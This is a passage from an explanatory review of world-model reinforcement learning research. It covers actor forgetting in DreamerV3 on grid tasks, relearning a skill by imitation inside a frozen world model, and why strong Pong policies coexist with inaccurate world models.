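Something like this may explain why, as Sobotka also found, the subnetworks emerge early in training and improve undertrained agents when applied as masks. Those agents may already have the useful weights, with other weights interfering.

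*Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* also describes a gradient-based method that uses the subnetworks to change what a trained agent does. The edits succeeded 90% of the time on average. They are better evidence than the masks, because each is meant to produce a particular change in behaviour. But they change the network's weights, not its latent state. An agent that turns left after seeing a certain object could start turning right because the edit changed its record of the object, or because the edit changed how the agent responds to the same record.

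### A lost skill and an intact reward predictor

In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, Nijjer (2026) trained DreamerV3 on four small grid tasks in sequence: unlocking a door (DoorKey), finding the gap in a wall (SimpleCrossing), passing a strip of deadly lava (LavaGap) and crossing two rooms (MultiRoom). The world model had 17 million parameters and the actor 1.8 million. The agent acted only in the current task, but a buffer stored all its earlier experience and the world model kept training on it, a method called replay.

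Returns on these tasks lie between 0 and 1, and Nijjer counted a task as retained if the agent averaged at least 0.6 at the end. Across three seeds, no agent retained all four tasks. Each fell below 0.6 only on SimpleCrossing, with final returns of 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25. Returns on the other three tasks stayed near 0.8 or above.

To find out whether the world model had lost the task too, Nijjer measured how well its reward predictor separated successes from other moments:

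D = average predicted reward at successful steps − average predicted reward at unrewarded steps

The retention ratio is D at the end of the whole sequence divided by D just after the agent learned the task. For SimpleCrossing it was 0.99, 1.06 and 1.01, so the reward predictor had lost nothing. Nijjer had expected it to get worse. The predictor also worked on the failing actor's own recent episodes, where D was 0.87, compared with 0.90 on selected older ones. It predicted no reward for failures. The model's predictions of when an episode ends were also still accurate.

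Nijjer counts the critic among the parts that survived, because its average value for states from old tasks rose from 0.84 to 0.91. This evidence is less convincing because a critic estimates the return of the current policy, which was failing at SimpleCrossing. If states from that task also received high values, those values may be overestimates.

### When the code changes under the actor

An actor can also fail when the latent state encodes the same information in a different form. Suppose the door-following agent's encoder keeps training and starts writing −1 for a door on the right and +1 for a door on the left. A new probe would still read the door's side perfectly, and a reward predictor trained alongside the encoder would adapt. But an actor with its old weights would go right with probability 0.12 instead of 0.88 when the door is on the right.

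Nijjer froze the actor after it had learned the first of two tasks, while the world model continued to learn. The agent's final returns on the old task were 0.0, 0.0 and 0.07. The actor's weights had not changed, so the failure must come from the latent state. However, this experiment used no replay, and training on the new task completely overwrote the old representation. The latent state may therefore have lost the information the actor needed, not just changed how it encoded that information.

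The code also drifts with replay, but less destructively. Nijjer encoded old observations with the later world model and measured the margin in favour of the old actions. It ended at −0.25, compared with 4.5 and 2.7 for more stable tasks.

A further experiment suggests that an old actor can still work after some drift in the latent code. Nijjer stored a frozen copy of the actor for each task and used the encoder's output to choose which copy to run. On the hardest task the stored actor averaged 0.62, while the continuously trained actor averaged 0.37 on SimpleCrossing. The stored copies could work only if they could still use most of the code after later training. If so, changes in the code explain only part of the loss on SimpleCrossing, and the actor's own further training caused much of it.

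### Relearning the skill inside a frozen world model

If the world model still contains what the task requires, an actor should be able to relearn the task from it. Nijjer froze each final world model and retrained the existing actor on imagined rollouts that began from stored SimpleCrossing states. The agent got no new experience of the real game. Nijjer tried two learning methods and allowed each 20,000 updates.

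Dreamer's usual reinforcement learning failed on all three seeds. One actor reached a return of 0.84 and then fell to 0.38. Another dropped to 0.0 and lost most of its ability at a second task. The third never exceeded 0.57.

The other method was imitation. The current actor produced imagined rollouts, the frozen reward and value predictors scored them, and the actor learned to copy its actions from the best quarter. The actor recovered the skill on all three seeds, with returns rising from 0.38 to 0.85, from 0.66 to 0.92 and from 0.66 to 0.85 within 7,500 updates. Because what the actors learned in imagination worked in the real game, the latent dynamics must have been fairly accurate for this task, which the tests of the reward predictor could not show.

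These actors had not lost the skill completely, since two of them started at 0.66. Imitation can only copy successes that the actor still sometimes produces, so it might fail with an actor that has forgotten everything. The run that briefly reached 0.84 shows that reinforcement learning could find the skill but didn't keep it.

Nijjer offers some untested explanations for the difference. Reinforcement learning trains the actor to increase a return that includes the critic's estimate, so the actor may optimize for values that no rollout achieves. Reinforcement learning updates also vary more and may damage other skills that share the same weights.

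Imitation can also go wrong, because the rollouts may be graded incorrectly. In LavaGap, 99.7% of imagined rollouts ended before the 15-step horizon, but the original grading method still counted values from after the end. Suppose the imagined agent walks into lava at step 5. The model keeps producing latent states up to step 15, and the critic may give the last one a value of 0.9, so the rollout looks like a success. In this task, between 10% and 38% of the rollouts the actor copied ended in lava.

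The corrected method multiplies each reward by the probability pₜ that the episode has lasted until step t:

earned reward = Σₜ γᵗ pₜ rₜ, where pₜ = c₀c₁…cₜ₋₁

Here cₖ is the predicted probability that the episode continues after step k. The critic's final value is treated the same way, and any rollout with an earned reward above 0.3 ranks above every rollout without one. With the old grades, the agent stayed above 0.6 in 27%, 19% and 42% of later LavaGap tests on the three seeds, compared with 95%, 100% and 67% with the new grades.

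Practising old tasks in this way throughout training let all three agents retain all four tasks, and three others retained a sequence of eight. The average score on SimpleCrossing was 0.82, compared with 0.68 when agents copied successful real episodes from the buffer instead. The imagined rollouts worked better, perhaps because they started from what the current actor does. These results come from small grid worlds, with three seeds and one order of tasks per sequence.

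### Five Pong agents and their world models

Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, found an apparently opposite pattern, in which the actor is good and the world model is poor. They trained five agents on Pong, where returns range from −21 (losing every point) to 21. The agents were DreamerV3, DIAMOND, STORM, TWISTER (which predicts latent states with a transformer) and Simulus (which predicts discrete image tokens).

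They then froze each finished world model and trained a new policy from scratch inside it, using the agent's own learning method. They repeated this using the same method for every agent, in which the new policy learns from the images the world model generates. The table gives average returns in the real game over 20 episodes, with one training seed per agent.

| Agent | Original policy | New policy, agent's own method | New policy, shared method |
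|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 | −21.0 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 | −19.7 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 | −8.4 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 | −9.3 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 | −21.0 |

The gap extends beyond Pong. New policies trained in the frozen models did worse than the originals in 22 to 26 of 26 Atari games, depending on which of the four agents was tested. For Simulus, the gap was small in Freeway, where the new policy scored 30.8 and the original 31.6, and the new policy did better in Demon Attack.

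The researchers let an independent policy, trained on the real game, play inside the Pong models to see what was wrong with them. The ball vanished in DreamerV3's model and reversed direction for no reason in Simulus's. The paddle did not respond properly to actions in STORM's model. The agents' original policies had produced games that looked consistent in the same models. In MuZero, He and colleagues similarly measured smaller errors for the actions that the agent tends to take.

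This suggests how a good policy can come from a poor model. During normal training, a policy that exploits an error in the model will repeat the same behavior in the real game and fail. The failure enters the training data, and the next update can correct the error. A new policy trained inside a frozen model gets no such correction and can keep learning behavior that works only in that model.

### Is the model or the learning method at fault?

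Nijjer's experiment shows that a world model can contain a skill that reinforcement learning fails to extract, so the low returns in Pong don't by themselves prove that the models lack the necessary information. The learning method also affected returns in Pong. The shared method scored 10 points lower than the agent's own method in DIAMOND's model and 5 points higher in TWISTER's, but neither method came close to the original policies.

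There is also direct evidence against the Pong models. Lu and colleagues retrained all five on one set of recordings, with an extra loss that covers only the ball's pixels:

L_ball = Σₚ mₚ(xₚ − x̂ₚ)² / max(1, Σₚ mₚ)

Here xₚ is the true value of pixel p, x̂ₚ is the predicted one, and mₚ is 1 for pixels that belong to the ball and 0 elsewhere. In the ball game from earlier, leaving out the ball adds only about 0.001 to the ordinary reconstruction error but would add 1 to this loss.

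With the shared learning method unchanged, adding the ball loss raised average returns from −19.2 to −13.4 for DreamerV3, from −9.6 to −1.0 for DIAMOND, from −20.3 to −8.3 for TWISTER and from −16.8 to −5.1 for Simulus. STORM stayed at −21. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best of three loss weights using the same returns they report. For DreamerV3, the other two weights gave −21.

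The recordings used to train the model mattered even more in one case. Without the ball loss, a Simulus model produced policies that averaged −16.8 when it was trained on games recorded by the DIAMOND agent, and 1.0 when it was trained on games recorded by the STORM agent. The learning method was again the same, so the difference must come from the models. Much of the failure in Pong therefore seems to be due to the models.

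The comparison with Nijjer is still imperfect, because the new Pong policies were trained from scratch while Nijjer's actors retained part of their skill. Another experiment by Lu and colleagues is a closer match. They froze the world model at the end of the usual training period and continued training the existing policy for half as long again. The agent kept collecting data from the real game, but the world model no longer learned from it.

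| Agent | Final return, world model still learning | Final return, world model frozen |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 1.0 | −21.0 |
| DIAMOND | 20.8 | 11.4 |
| TWISTER | 21.0 | 8.8 |
| Simulus | 14.8 | 18.9 |
| STORM | 20.4 | 20.0 |

STORM's policy kept its skill while training in a frozen model, although a new policy had learned nothing useful from such a model. The trained policy may have kept its skill only because its updates roughly cancelled out, as they do when the predicted returns hardly depend on the action. When the researchers instead froze STORM's model halfway through the usual period, the final return was −7.2.

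DreamerV3's collapse looks more like the failures in Nijjer's reinforcement learning runs. Imitating graded rollouts might have prevented it, but Lu and colleagues tested only reinforcement learning. Imitation would also depend on the model's grades, which may be poor if the ball disappears in the model.

### What the actor needs

Once a trained actor has stopped learning, its latent state has to contain the information that the task depends on and keep it in a form that the actor's weights can use. The actor doesn't need a world model that can simulate the game. Four of the five Pong agents won easily with models that made obvious errors, although DIAMOND's policy has its own encoder and so isn't evidence about the latent state of a world model.

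An actor that is still learning needs a stable latent code and training that favours the right actions. DreamerV3's actor lost its skill at Pong even though the whole world model, including the encoder, was frozen and the code could not drift. For training to favour the right actions, the predictions must be good enough to rank the actions the actor is considering in the situations it reaches, and the learning method must turn those rankings into lasting behaviour.

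An actor that starts from scratch reaches a much wider range of situations, so its model has to be accurate in more of them. If the model is good enough, an actor can learn in imagination without any new experience. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* reports that Dreamer 4, a later agent in the series, learned this way from recorded data alone to obtain diamonds in Minecraft, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.
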